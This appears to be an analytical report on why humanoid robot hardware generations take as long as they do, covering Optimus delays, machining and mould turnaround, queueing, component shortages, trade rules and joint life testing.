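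Tesla has pushed Optimus deliveries to late 2027, partly because of problems with the robot's hand (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). On the October earnings call, an Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts of the hardware and said that the custom gears still raised concerns about reliability. Musk explained that the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet withstand constant wear, and that the robot must not wear out after a month of use. He also said Tesla is still working through problems with the AI architecture. A team can update the software of a robot it has already delivered, but a worn gear has to be physically replaced.

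Musk expects to solve these problems and start deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. In December 2026, he also said he expected production at scale in about the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网's report from the annual shareholders' meeting, *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). Tesla had earlier aimed for limited sales to businesses by late 2026, so outside deliveries have slipped by about a year.

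The 34 months in the table is therefore a low estimate. Parts of the design are still changing while the factory builds the robot. If Musk's new date holds and the third generation counts as finished only when customers can get one, the interval from Gen 2 is 48 months.

Tesla is probably not unusually slow. Lambert thinks XPeng, a Chinese carmaker with a humanoid programme, and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along and face the same difficulties with hands, durability and AI. Such delays are probably more common than the public record shows, because some companies don't announce dates in advance.

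### Whether the intervals have shortened since 2022

At first sight, the intervals between hardware generations have shortened. Eight of the intervals in the table began in September 2022 or later, and their median is 14.5 months. The three that began earlier lasted 25, 31 and 98 months.

Much of this difference arises because an interval enters the table only when the next generation appears. An interval that began in August 2023 can be counted by December 2026 only if it lasted 40 months or less. A repeat of the eight-year wait for a new Atlas could not show up before 2030. Recent data therefore contain too many short intervals, whatever the true trend.

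Comparing each company's intervals with its own earlier ones avoids some of this problem. Three companies in the table have completed two intervals since 2022, and the second was longer each time. Tesla went from 15 months to 34, Figure from 10 to 14, and 1X from 6 to 8. Boston Dynamics sped up, from 98 months to 21, but only after it had stopped using its robot mainly for research.

AI tools improved greatly over the same years and may still have sped up hardware development. The later robots were harder to design because the companies wanted to manufacture and sell them, and without better simulators the second intervals might have been longer still. Any speedup would also be hard to detect because it would be small. At the invented cycle's maximum speedup of 1.44, a 21-month generation would still take just under 15 months, a saving smaller than the gap between Figure and Unitree.

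Money is a more obvious explanation for the number of new robots since 2022. Figure did not exist before that year, and investors valued it at $39 billion by late 2025. Humanoid, which Artem Sokolov founded in 2024, already has more than 200 engineers and researchers. Funding on this scale pays for overlapping teams, spare prototypes and rush orders, all of which shorten the time between unveilings. But Tesla has more money than any of the start-ups and the longest recent interval, so extra funding evidently does not solve the problem of making durable fingers.

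Suppliers could shorten or lengthen the time between generations. TrendForce argues that Chinese firms gain from having suppliers nearby, though Unitree's two intervals do not show this. Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder* reports that Musk blames Chinese curbs on magnet exports for a delay of two to three months at Tesla, which is less than a tenth of the 34 months between Gen 2 and the start of production.

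## Turnaround times for machined parts, moulds and circuit boards

Robot makers buy components such as the magnets that delayed Tesla, but a prototype also needs custom parts made to the team's own drawings. In a humanoid, these include gearbox housings, leg structures and sensor brackets, according to Fictiv, a company that takes orders for custom parts and passes them to a network of factories. Most joints also need a circuit board that fits inside them.

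Most published turnaround times for custom parts come from the companies that sell them. These times are good evidence of what a customer can order today, but weaker evidence of how long it would take to get all the parts for a robot, because the fastest quotes usually apply to simple parts in small numbers.

### Machined metal parts

A mill or lathe cuts a machined part out of a solid block. Before cutting starts, the shop quotes a price and writes the toolpath, the sequence of movements the cutter will follow. A machinist then clamps the block and sets up the tools, and may have to turn the part over and repeat the set-up for each side. After cutting, some parts need heat treatment to harden them, or a coating against wear and corrosion. Inspection and shipping come last.

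Protolabs, an American manufacturer, quotes three working days for a milled part in its *Lead Times*, or the same day with express service. Anodising, which grows a hard oxide layer on aluminium, adds five days, and a report of the part's measured dimensions adds three to seven. An anodised part with its report therefore takes 11 to 15 days, and express service would shorten that by at most three.

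These extra days depend heavily on the factory. Protolabs' New Hampshire site starts from four days, adds nothing for clear or black anodising, and adds two days for the hardest type. The part needs only an hour or two in the tank at any site, so most of the five days is probably transport and queueing.

The fastest services also restrict what customers can order. Parts Badger offers delivery in two to eight working days in *Get CNC Machined Parts in Days, Not Months*, but only for simple shapes in common alloys, accurate to 0.005 inch (0.13 mm). The bearing seats in a joint housing usually need to be several times more accurate. Lesage, in *New five-day lead times for your CNC parts*, announces a five-day service from American and European shops that takes at most two different parts per order, with up to five copies of each. However, Arora (2025), in *Protolabs expands CNC machining service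 with advanced capabilities*, reports that Protolabs now delivers parts with tighter tolerances in as little as five days.

For Western customers, ordering from abroad usually takes longer. Protolabs also passes orders to partner factories, and quotes 5 to 13 days for parts from American partners and 11 to 23 days for parts "manufactured globally". Fabcon, an American competitor that benefits if Chinese shops look slow, says Chinese online services take two to four weeks, or 7 to 15 days for express orders, before shipping. Customers in Chinese manufacturing cities avoid freight and customs, and can sometimes get parts the same day.

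### Soft and hard moulds

An injection mould is a metal block with a cavity in the shape of the part, into which a machine forces molten plastic. A toolmaker designs the mould, including the channels for plastic and cooling water and the pins that push the finished part out, then cuts the metal, moulds the first samples, measures them and corrects the cavity. Fictiv reports that more than a third of its customers' moulds need design changes during validation, and that each change usually takes three to five days.

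The main choice is how hard the metal should be. Toolmakers can cut aluminium more than twice as fast as steel, and it needs no heat treatment, but it wears out sooner, especially if the plastic contains glass fibre. P20, a fairly soft tool steel, lasts longer and is easy to weld, so a toolmaker can add metal as well as remove it. For the hardest moulds, toolmakers usually cut the rough shape, harden the steel in a furnace and then finish it more slowly. The table combines figures from Fictiv, Protolabs and Prototek, another custom manufacturer.

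| Mould | Quoted time | Parts before it wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 7 to 20 days, or 1 to 3 days express | About 10,000 |
| P20 steel | 10 to 25 days to first samples | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Hardened steel | 10 to 15 weeks | 500,000 to over 1 million |

Sellers disagree about how long aluminium moulds last, depending partly on what they sell. Fictiv, which seldom uses aluminium, gives a life of 10,000 parts or fewer, while Protolabs' *Aluminum vs. Steel Tooling* gives 10,000 or more. Protolabs also lists starting prices of $1,500 for an aluminium mould and $50,000 or more for a steel one, so a mistake in a steel mould is expensive as well as slow to correct.

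A team can also 3D-print the mould. Tech Foundry's *Injection Molding* describes a workshop at the University of California, Davis, that prints some mould cavities in heat-resistant resin, though it gets a better finish and more consistent parts from machined metal. Stratasys, which makes 3D printers, recommends printed moulds for small batches and for testing a design before production, but acknowledges that they do not replace hardened steel moulds.

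### Circuit boards

To make a circuit board, a factory etches the copper on laminate sheets into wiring, presses the layers together under heat, drills them and plates the holes. The components have to arrive before assembly, when a machine places them on solder paste and an oven melts the solder. An engineer then powers the board for the first time and checks each function, a step called bring-up.

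In *PCB Fabrication Services and Production Time*, the Chinese manufacturer JLCPCB quotes 24 hours for five small bare boards with two layers, two to five days for four layers and six to seven days for six. The motor driver board in a robot joint is usually at the slower end of that range, and may need thicker copper than these quotes cover. Ordinary fabrication, without a quick-turn service, takes two to eight weeks depending on the board and the manufacturer's workload, according to Altium's *PCB Manufacturers Offering the Shortest Turnaround Times*.

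Assembled boards take longer than bare ones, mainly because of the components. NextPCB quotes three to four weeks for an ordinary order and three to seven working days for an express one. It attributes the difference to faster engineering reviews and to keeping common components in stock. EBest (2026) quotes 7 to 15 working days once every component is available, and warns that a rush fee cannot make up for a missing material. Couriers and customs add more time. In Altium's *How to Compare PCB Manufacturing Services for Your Board*, a designer recalls forgetting to allow time for shipping the components and the fabricated boards to the assembler.

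### Why most of the time is waiting

Express services suggest that physical work takes up little of an ordinary lead time. If Protolabs can ship a part on the day of the order for a higher price, cutting cannot account for most of the usual three days.

Rajan Suri, an industrial engineer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, has spent decades measuring these waits. According to a summary of his work in The Fabricator, a trade magazine, an order often sits for days or weeks as raw stock, half-finished work or finished goods. AMIA Systems, a software firm that trains its staff on his methods, says that somebody is working on an order for only 1 to 5 percent of the total time. Suri teaches companies to reduce waiting, so he probably sees disproportionately many slow factories, but even at 20 percent, an order would spend most of its time waiting.

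Little's law, named after John Little, who proved it in 1961, gives the average wait:

lead time = work in progress / throughput

If a machine shop has 40 jobs on the floor and finishes 8 a day, a new job takes 5 days on average, even if it needs only an hour of cutting. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) applies the same calculation to a chip factory that starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has 45,000 in process, so a wafer takes 45 days on average. The law holds for long-run averages in any stable system, whatever order it handles jobs in.

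If one robot company pays a rush fee to jump the queue, every job it passes waits a little longer. The average wait stays at 5 days as long as the shop still finishes 8 jobs a day and has 40 on the floor. To shorten the wait for everybody, the shop has to finish more jobs a day or keep fewer in progress.

How many jobs pile up depends largely on utilisation, the share of the time that a machine is in use. The simplest queueing model has one machine, jobs that arrive at random, and job times that vary a lot. If u is the utilisation, then:

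average wait = average job time × u / (1 - u)

When a machine is busy 50 percent of the time, a job waits as long as it takes to do. At 80 percent it waits four times as long, and at 90 percent nine times, so a two-hour job would wait 18 hours. The wait rises steeply because a machine that is almost always busy has little idle time to catch up after a delay.

Even a very busy machine would have no queue if every job arrived and finished on schedule, but in real shops many do not. Daigle (2017), in *Quality Improvement, Inventory Management, Lead Time Reduction and Production Scheduling*, studied the machine shop at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research centre. Jobs took about an hour longer than planned on average, and some estimates were wrong by 20 hours or more. The supervisor guessed that one to six unplanned jobs came in each week, and each employee had a 5 percent chance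 of being off sick on any given day.

The simple formula can't explain all of the waiting. It gives the share of time a job spends on the machine as 1 - u, so Suri's 1 to 5 percent would require machines to run 95 to 99 percent of the time. Other delays must add to the queues. A shop with one eight-hour shift, five days a week, works only 40 of the week's 168 hours, and Yauch writes in *Ten Things You Should Know About Quick Response Manufacturing* that quoting and order processing can take up more than half of the lead time.

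Late deliveries also delay robot prototypes, because assembly has to wait for the last part. Daigle points out that a part that passes through three shops, each on time 90 percent of the time, is on time only 72.9 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a prototype that needs 20 custom parts, each with an independent 90 percent chance of arriving on time, would have only a 12 percent chance of getting them all on time.

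### What money can and cannot remove

Spare capacity removes much of the queueing. Yauch, who directs the centre that Suri founded, recommends leaving 15 to 25 percent of capacity unused. In the simple model, the wait for a machine is 19 job times at 95 percent utilisation, about 6 at 85 percent and 3 at 75 percent. In Design World's *Protolabs digital manufacturing model makes speed and on demand production affordable*, a product manager says Protolabs deliberately owns more machines than it needs, so its lead time stays at three days when orders surge.

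*Leveraging Strategic Demand Variability* (Suri, de Treville and colleagues, 2025) describes a Belgian metalworking firm, Provan, that cut the time for a major product line from about four weeks to three days. Provan grouped its machines into small units, each serving one type of customer, and kept spare capacity at the busiest steps. One large customer moved work back from a low-cost supplier abroad and accepted an 11 percent higher price because it saved on storage and rush freight. Suri chose Provan as a success story from more than 400 projects, so it shows what is possible but not what is typical. Daigle similarly calculates that extra capacity in one assembly area at Applied Materials, a semiconductor equipment maker, would cut lead times there from five or six days to under two.

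AI could lengthen these queues if it lets robot teams design and order many more variants. If a shop at 80 percent utilisation receives 10 percent more orders, its utilisation rises to 88 percent and its average wait rises from 4 job times to more than 7. Unless shops added machines, the extra orders would delay every customer's parts.

Physical processes set a minimum turnaround time that paying more cannot remove. A cutter overheats or breaks if it removes metal too fast, the layers of a circuit board have to cure in the press, and plastic has to cool before it leaves the mould. JLCPCB sometimes has to bake components before soldering, which can take 48 hours. The minimum is short for most custom parts, and Protolabs can finish a simple machined part in a day. The minimum for hard moulds is much longer, because the steel has to be rough cut, hardened and then slowly finished. ZetarMold,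 a moulding company, attributes 60 to 70 percent of the 4 to 12 weeks of a moulding project to making the mould, but says that overlapping some steps can save two to three weeks on an urgent job.

### One change to a joint housing

If a test shows that the wall around a bearing in an elbow actuator flexes too much, an engineer might make the wall 2 mm thicker.

If the housing is machined aluminium, the shop generates a new toolpath and cuts a new part for each change. Protolabs quotes seven working days for parts with high requirements made at its New Hampshire site. Hard anodising and a first inspection each add two days, so each change takes 11 working days.

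If the housing is moulded plastic, the time depends on the mould. Thickening the wall means cutting metal out of the mould, which takes three to five days on a P20 mould by Fictiv's figures. ZetarMold allows 5 to 10 working days for sampling and approval, for a total of roughly 8 to 15 days, about the same as for the machined part. Thinning the wall would be harder, because the toolmaker would have to weld steel into the cavity and cut it again.

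If the company has already paid for a hardened mould and the design change is too large to make by modifying it, the company needs a new mould, which takes 10 to 15 weeks, roughly five to seven times as long as machining a new housing. A die-cast aluminium housing would probably be similarly slow, since molten metal needs a heat-resistant steel mould and the bearing seats would still need machining after casting.

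The hardness of the tool therefore affects turnaround time more than the choice between machining and moulding does. Fictiv advises customers to 3D-print a set of parts before ordering a mould, and says this greatly reduces the number of corrections.

### What software has already shortened

Preparing to machine a part used to take at least a day, while somebody priced the job, wrote the toolpath and fetched the metal. Protolabs's software now writes the machine's commands while calculating the quote, and the company often starts cutting within half an hour of scheduling the order. Most of its machining quotes go out automatically. Design World described this system soon after Protolabs bought its New Hampshire factory in 2017, so these time savings came before the current generation of AI tools and won't be repeated.

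Online platforms have since made instant quotes common. According to a Robotics and Automation News article that reads like an advertisement, engineers can now get a price, a delivery date and comments on their design immediately instead of waiting days. Fictiv claims that its platform shortens hardware development by 30 to 40 percent, but offers no supporting data.

Board makers have saved time by overlapping steps. JLCPCB's *SMT Service Lead Time Overview* describes how the company cuts the solder stencil, collects the components and prepares the placement data while the bare boards are still in production. The company says that more than 90 percent of orders finish assembly within 24 to 48 hours of the boards being ready.

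AI could reduce some of the remaining delays at JLCPCB. If the company's engineers find an unclear marking or a component that does not fit its pads, they stop the order until the customer replies. An AI agent could answer in minutes, at any hour. Some of the time a robot team spends waiting for parts therefore depends on intellectual work, and belongs in the portion of Amdahl's formula that AI can speed up.

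The hypothetical 26-week cycle allowed eight weeks for parts. If everything arrived in three weeks, the upper end of EBest's quote for assembled boards, the cycle would take 21 weeks. If design were also ten times faster, it would take 13.8 weeks, a speed-up of 1.88, compared with 1.38 if parts still took eight weeks. That would require the purchased motors, gearboxes, sensors and chips to arrive within three weeks too.

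## Supplier lead times for motors, gearboxes, sensors and chips

A robot team can send the drawing for a bracket to another machine shop if the first is too busy. Bought components are harder to replace, because few companies make precision reducers and a joint designed around one motor often won't accept another. A humanoid also needs bearings, encoders (sensors that measure a joint's angle), drives (the electronics that power a motor) and chips, and assembly cannot finish until the last part arrives.

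If a prototype depends on 100 separate orders, each with an independent 99 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them do is 37 percent (0.99^100). Raising that to 90 percent would require each order to have a 99.9 percent chance of arriving on time. The number of orders matters more than the number of parts, since thirty identical gears in one box arrive together.

Delays often have a common cause, such as a port closure that holds up twenty orders at once. The late parts then fall in fewer builds, so more builds get a complete kit than calculated. But a team can often speed up one late order with a phone call, which seldom works when twenty orders are late together.

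### Ordinary lead times

Makers of robot components mostly quote delivery times to each customer instead of publishing them. For strain wave reducers, LeanSupplAI's *Sourcing actuators, harmonic drives, and grippers without locking into one OEM* advises buyers to allow 12 to 16 weeks in 2026 for first articles, the sample parts that a customer inspects before ordering more. That is a rule of thumb from a company blog, but the order backlog at Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese firm that leads this market, gives a similar figure. The company had ¥21.9 billion of unfilled orders in March 2026, according to the financial site Envalith, and sales of ¥59.6 billion over the previous year, according to Stock Analysis' *Harmonic Drive Systems Income Statement* (2026). Dividing the backlog by sales, an application of Little's law, gives an average wait of about 19 weeks. A standard gear probably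 arrives sooner, because some customers order months ahead and the backlog includes complete actuators.

For other components, the best available guide is McKinsey's ranking of supply risks. McKinsey rates motors as low-risk because factories already make them in huge numbers for electric cars and industrial machines. Encoders are medium-risk because they are easy to buy, but many types respond too slowly for a robot that has to balance. Six-axis force sensors, which measure pushes and twists in every direction, are high-risk because a few specialised firms make them and each sensor needs careful calibration. The ranking covers mass production up to 2035, so it is only indirect evidence about prototypes, but slow calibration also delays small orders.

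Custom variants take longer, and how much longer depends on the change. Machining a new bolt pattern into a housing takes days or weeks. A new motor diameter requires new tooling for the steel core, new windings and new samples to test. McKinsey also notes that strain wave gears take a long time to qualify, which means passing the tests a customer runs before accepting a new part.

Some of this work has to happen in sequence. Kollmorgen, an American motor maker, recommends choosing the gear for each joint first, then designing the motor to suit it. Robot makers often use frameless motors, which come as a bare rotor and stator to build into the joint, and a late change of gear can mean restarting the motor design.

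A long wait for gears can cancel most of the gain from faster design. In the hypothetical 26-week cycle, the team designs for 8 weeks and then waits 8 weeks for parts. Suppose it already knows which gears it needs and orders them on the first day. If they take 14 weeks, they arrive before the other parts and cause no delay. If AI cuts the design work to 0.8 weeks, the other parts arrive after 8.8 weeks, but the gears still take 14. The cycle then lasts 24 weeks instead of 18.8, a speed-up of 1.08 instead of 1.38.

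### The shortages of 2021 to 2023

Lead times can also change faster than a team can plan for. The best record is for chips, because Susquehanna Financial Group, an American broker, has tracked their average wait since 2017. Before the pandemic the wait was usually 10 to 15 weeks, according to SemiMedia's *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023). Bloomberg's *Chip Lead Times Stretch to 16 Weeks Indicating More Supply Angst* (2021) described a worsening shortage in March 2021. Tech Brew's *Companies now have to wait more than 20 weeks for semiconductors* (2021) reported that by that summer waits were growing fastest for chips used in cars, home electronics and industrial machinery. Susquehanna then changed its method and revised its earlier estimates, according to the Taipei Times (2022), so part of the jump between August and December 2021 may come from the new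 method.

| Month | Average chip lead time (weeks) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 12.7 | TechSpot |
| July 2020 | 12.6 | Tech Brew |
| March 2021 | 16 | Bloomberg |
| April 2021 | 17 | Bloomberg |
| July 2021 | 20.2 | Tech Brew |
| August 2021 | 21 | Bloomberg |
| December 2021 | 25.8 | Taipei Times |
| February 2022 | 26.2 | Bloomberg |
| May 2022 | 27.1 | Bloomberg |
| September 2022 | 26.3 | Bloomberg |
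| December 2022 | about 24 | SemiMedia |

The averages understate the problem for robots, because every motor drive needs a microcontroller, a small processor that controls the current. The wait for microcontrollers reached 35.7 weeks in February 2022, according to Bloomberg. Other data show longer average waits for chips overall. Bain's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner*, which uses prices and lead times collected by LevaData, puts the average at 27 weeks in January 2023, down from a peak of 36 weeks a year earlier.

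Supply took about three years to return to normal. In early 2024, the average wait for automotive chips was 14.3 weeks, and waits for most types were back at their pre-pandemic levels, according to TechInsights' *Tracker*. The exceptions were two types that motor drives need, embedded processors and discretes (single components such as power transistors), which still took more than 20 weeks.

Gearboxes became scarce at the same time. Harmonic Drive Systems' orders rose 128 percent in the year to March 2022, while its sales rose 54 percent, according to its annual report. The table combines that report with the company's report for the following year and the 2026 figures from Envalith and Stock Analysis. The last column is the backlog divided by the year's sales, which gives a rough average wait.

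| Year to March | Orders (¥ billion) | Sales (¥ billion) | Backlog at year end (¥ billion) | Backlog in weeks of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 41.7 | 37.0 | 13.4 | 19 |
| 2022 | 94.8 | 57.1 | 50.3 | 46 |
| 2023 | 55.8 | 71.5 | 31.6 | 23 |
| 2026 | 61.6 | 59.6 | 21.9 | 19 |

A robot maker that ordered gears from Harmonic Drive Systems in March 2022 could therefore have expected to wait most of a year, unless the company made exceptions for small orders. The company also reported that the chip shortage was forcing some of its customers to cut production at the same time.

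Harmonic Drive responded by adding machines. Its *Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant* (2021) sets out a plan to raise capacity from 150,000 gears a month to 220,000 by August 2022, an increase of 47 percent. Although the building had been finished in 2019, the annual report gives March 2023 as the expansion's completion date and 38 percent as the increase. By then, annual orders had fallen by 41 percent, and sales fell by 22 percent the following year.

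Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory controls and drives, took more than $10 billion of orders in the year to September 2022 but delivered $7.8 billion of products and services, adding over a quarter of a year's sales to its backlog. That summer, despite a record backlog, it cut the midpoint of its sales growth forecast because it could not get enough parts. In the *ROK Q3 2023 Earnings Call*, its chief executive, Blake Moret, said he expected lead times for all products to return to pre-pandemic levels by the end of 2023.

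### Double ordering

These backlogs overstate real demand, because customers who fear a shortage often order more than they need, or order the same part from two distributors and plan to cancel one. A gear maker that ships 1,000 gears a month and has orders for 3,000 has a lead time of three months. If its customers all double their orders, the backlog grows to 6,000 and the lead time to six months, although nobody needs more gears than before. The longer lead time then gives customers a reason to order even further ahead.

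In April 2021, Bloomberg was already reporting analysts' fears that over-ordering would lead to excess stock and then a steep drop in demand. Both happened. Chip inventories were worth $81 billion at the end of 2022, 38 percent more than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that the contract manufacturer Jabil (2023) cites. Harmonic Drive Systems attributes part of its 41 percent fall in orders to heavy advance ordering the year before. Its Japanese gear business swung the most, with orders down 65 percent and the backlog shrinking from 48 weeks of sales to less than 10.

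Customers seem mostly to have ordered early rather than placed duplicate orders. Harmonic Drive Systems reported cancellations of ¥2.0 billion in the year to March 2022 and ¥4.3 billion in the next, together about 4 percent of its orders over the two years. But an early order can delay another customer's prototype as much as a duplicate one, because the gear sits in a warehouse while that customer waits for it.

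Published lead times were also slow to fall. SemiMedia's *Chip lead times continue to shorten* (2023) says distributors were reluctant to quote shorter times because customers might cancel, so real waits were probably falling faster. Moret expected Rockwell's orders to drop as lead times improved, a stage he called "a little scary" in Smart Industry's *Rockwell CEO*, but he thought orders would recover once customers had used up their stock.

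### Magnets, memory chips and trade rules

In 2025, the shortage moved to the strongest permanent magnets, which had been easy to buy. These magnets contain rare-earth metals, and China controls about 69 percent of rare-earth mining and 90 percent of processing, according to McKinsey. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for some of these metals and for magnets that contain them.

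Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla's Optimus had been delayed by two to three months, Teslarati reported. "We had robots with no arms," he said. The arms were affected because their motors have to be as small as possible, which requires strong magnets. Musk spoke of a ban, whereas McKinsey describes licensing changes that made supply more volatile. McKinsey still rates magnets as high-risk components in 2026, although it rates the motors that contain them as low-risk.

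Musk concluded that Tesla has to make all the parts in the United States. Teslarati also reports that Tesla is certifying suppliers in China for Optimus parts, so the company evidently does not expect to do that soon.

Memory chips became scarce in late 2025, as AI data centres bought more of the world's output. A robot's main computer needs memory, but a team building ten prototypes needs only ten computers and can usually afford to pay more. The shortage probably matters more to companies that want to sell robots cheaply.

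American trade policy has since added a different uncertainty. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, put foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots, on a list of products that cannot get its approval. According to *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, this keeps new models, and in some cases modified ones, out of the American market. The rule depends on where a robot is made, not who makes it. Older models can stay on sale, and companies can apply for exemptions, which the Department of War has granted in batches since September.

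The FCC's rule covers finished robots, so an American company can still import gears and motors for its own prototypes. The rule affects foreign makers that sell in the United States more, because a new hardware generation now needs an exemption. American labs that do research on imported robots may also have to keep using the old models.

A second measure that could affect components came on 28 October 2026, when President Trump found that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. He imposed no tariffs, but told officials to negotiate with other countries and report back within 180 days, or by about 26 April 2027. The Commerce Department concluded that the United States imports most types of robots, machinery and components and underuses its existing factories, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics,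 Industrial Machinery* (2026).

Tariffs on parts would make prototypes more expensive, but their effect on lead times is harder to predict. The investigation also covered machine tools and laser cutters, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*, so tariffs could discourage American machine shops from buying the spare capacity that keeps their queues short. The Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) notes that the proclamation also mentions subsidies for American production. Those would encourage shops to buy more capacity. Meanwhile, importers who expect tariffs in April have good reason to order early, as gear and chip buyers did in 2021.

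### How many robots the supply of reducers allows

All of these shocks hit an industry that makes few humanoids. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that the world built about 16,000 in 2025. They calculate how many it could build if every component of each type went into humanoids:

| Component | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
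| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The world produces about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a humanoid needs six, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers set the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four needed per robot. The supply of cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings is enough for far more robots than anyone plans to build.

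The actual ceiling today is lower, because factory arms and machine tools will keep using reducers. The estimate also assumes a fairly simple robot. Denain and Rivière think hands like Tesla's could triple the number of reducers per robot. They count roughly 50 actuators in each hand, but McKinsey counts 50 in the pair, so the increase may be smaller. Denain and Rivière doubt this will hold back the first useful robots, since software has often made up for the limits of simple grippers.

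The ceiling could be lower still if humanoids turn out to need gears of the quality Harmonic Drive Systems makes, because many of the 12 million strain wave gears a year that Denain and Rivière count may not be good enough. Harmonic Drive Systems planned for only 2.6 million a year at its Japanese plants after the 2022 expansion, and more than a third of those were for cars.

There are also good reasons to expect the ceilings to rise. Denain and Rivière note that makers of reducers work to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and don't need clean rooms, so they can expand more easily than chip makers. Chinese firms are investing heavily and accepting low margins. Denain and Rivière treat a doubling of output by 2028 and a fourfold increase by 2030 as reasonable minimums, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surged, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times. Their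 forecast assumes that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion without help from very capable AI.

New production methods could also shorten lead times. Schaeffler, a German supplier of car parts, plans to mass-produce strain wave gears for humanoids from 2027 by forming the metal instead of cutting it, according to Humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production*. Forming should be faster once production is running, but it needs dies, so a customer who wants a slightly different gear may wait longer than for a machined one.

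In November 2026, J.P. Morgan named hands, actuators, "the brain" and production capacity as the bottlenecks for humanoids, Reuters reported. This supports the concern about reducers, which are a main part of most actuators. But the bank gives more weight to hands than Epoch's report does, and it also counts AI as a bottleneck. It expects American output of 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids in 2030. At the component counts above, that would take 60 to 80 percent of today's supply of planetary reducers, so the forecast depends on suppliers expanding. J.P. Morgan also recommends shares in several component makers, which gives it an interest in describing components as scarce.

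None of these ceilings directly limits prototypes. A company that builds 100 prototypes a year needs about 600 planetary reducers, or 0.02 percent of world output. But its orders could end up in the same queue as orders for mass production. Harmonic Drive Systems' backlog grew from 19 to 46 weeks of sales after its orders slightly more than doubled, and a boom in humanoids could cause similar delays for every team still developing one.

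### Ways to shorten the wait

The simplest remedy is to keep parts in stock. If the parts for 90 of the 100 orders in the first example are already on the shelf, only ten orders can be late, and the chance of a complete kit rises from 37 to 90 percent. Teams can afford to stock parts for prototypes because they build only a few robots, though a redesign can make those parts useless.

AI could reduce that waste through better planning. An AI system that runs the design work could order a gear as soon as it has calculated the joint torque, before anyone has drawn the housing. It could also compare many designs and buy the sizes that most of them share. Both require forecasting the team's decisions, but no new robotics.

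A second supplier protects against ordinary delays. If a team orders each of the 100 parts from two independent suppliers, and each supplier delivers on time 99 percent of the time, the chance of having every part on time is 99 percent. But if every team double-ordered like this, the queues would grow. A second supplier also doesn't help when both suppliers are waiting on the same source, and most magnet makers depend on Chinese processing.

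LeanSupplAI suggests alternatives to Harmonic Drive Systems, including the Chinese firm Leaderdrive and Spinea's cycloidal gears. A team that switched to a cycloidal gear would have to redesign the joint around its different shape and weight, then test the joint again. AI could search suppliers' catalogues for substitutes and do most of the redesign, but the team would still have to run the test.

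Making actuators in-house, as many humanoid makers do, removes one supplier from the chain, and McKinsey says it speeds up iteration. Apptronik, a Texan robot maker, has designed about 80 actuators for its Apollo humanoid, according to a MarketWatch article summarised by the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Its chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says actuators for conventional robots don't suit humanoids well.

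In-house design didn't protect Tesla from the magnet shortage. Making the gears as well would take precision machines and years of practice. Harmonic Drive Systems has made these gears since 1970, and its expansion still finished late.

Designing around catalogue parts avoids the extra wait for a custom variant. Kollmorgen's *Building Humanoid Robots* (2023) says that strain wave gears suitable for robot joints are available off the shelf. Kollmorgen sells motors to go with them. Cardenas would probably object that the result is too heavy, but that matters less for a prototype, where a heavy shoulder does little harm to a test of the fingers.

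AI could make this remedy much more useful, because adapting a joint to a different part is mostly design work. Suppose the preferred gear takes 14 weeks, but a slightly larger one is in stock. An AI system might redraw the housing in a day, and a machine shop could make it in 11 working days, as in the earlier elbow example. The team would get the joint nearly 12 weeks sooner, though it would be somewhat heavier and need a new round of tests.

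## Life testing of robot joints and actuators

A team that swaps in a slightly larger gear can check the new joint's torque, speed and temperature in a day or two. Testing whether the joint will last 10,000 hours at its normal load takes 417 days, even if it runs day and night. That is about as long as the 14 months between the Figure 02 and Figure 03 robots.

Engineers usually run an accelerated life test, at a higher load, speed or temperature than in service, and use a formula to convert the result to service life. The conversion is reliable for some kinds of failure but poor for others.

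### How joints fail

Harmonic Drive's *Component Sets SHG/SHF*, a gear catalogue, describes the three parts of a strain wave gear. The motor turns the wave generator, an oval hub with a thin ball bearing around it. The wave generator bends a thin toothed cup into an oval, so that the cup's teeth mesh with a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the motor moves the cup by only two teeth. Each turn also bends every part of the cup's rim outwards twice. At 2,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), that is 2.4 billion bends in 10,000 hours.

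A strain wave gear's steel cup bends repeatedly as the gear turns, but in normal use the stress is too low to crack it. Harmonic Drive (2014), in a catalogue for a related series, rates the cup for infinite fatigue life and bases the gear's expected life on the wave generator's bearing. The balls in the bearing roll over the same narrow track until small flakes of steel break away, and the gear then runs roughly and soon fails.

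Shocks are more dangerous for the cup. The catalogue limits it to about 10,000 lifetime bends at the highest permitted torque. In the worked example, a 0.15-second emergency stop uses up about eight of them, so the gear can take 1,190 such stops. A humanoid that stumbled equally hard ten times a day would reach the limit in four months.

As the teeth of planetary gears wear, the play between them (backlash) grows. Ten arcminutes (a sixth of a degree) of backlash in a shoulder lets a hand 70 cm away move by 2 mm. That would have been 40% of the 5 mm tolerance Figure 02 had in its sheet-metal task at BMW.

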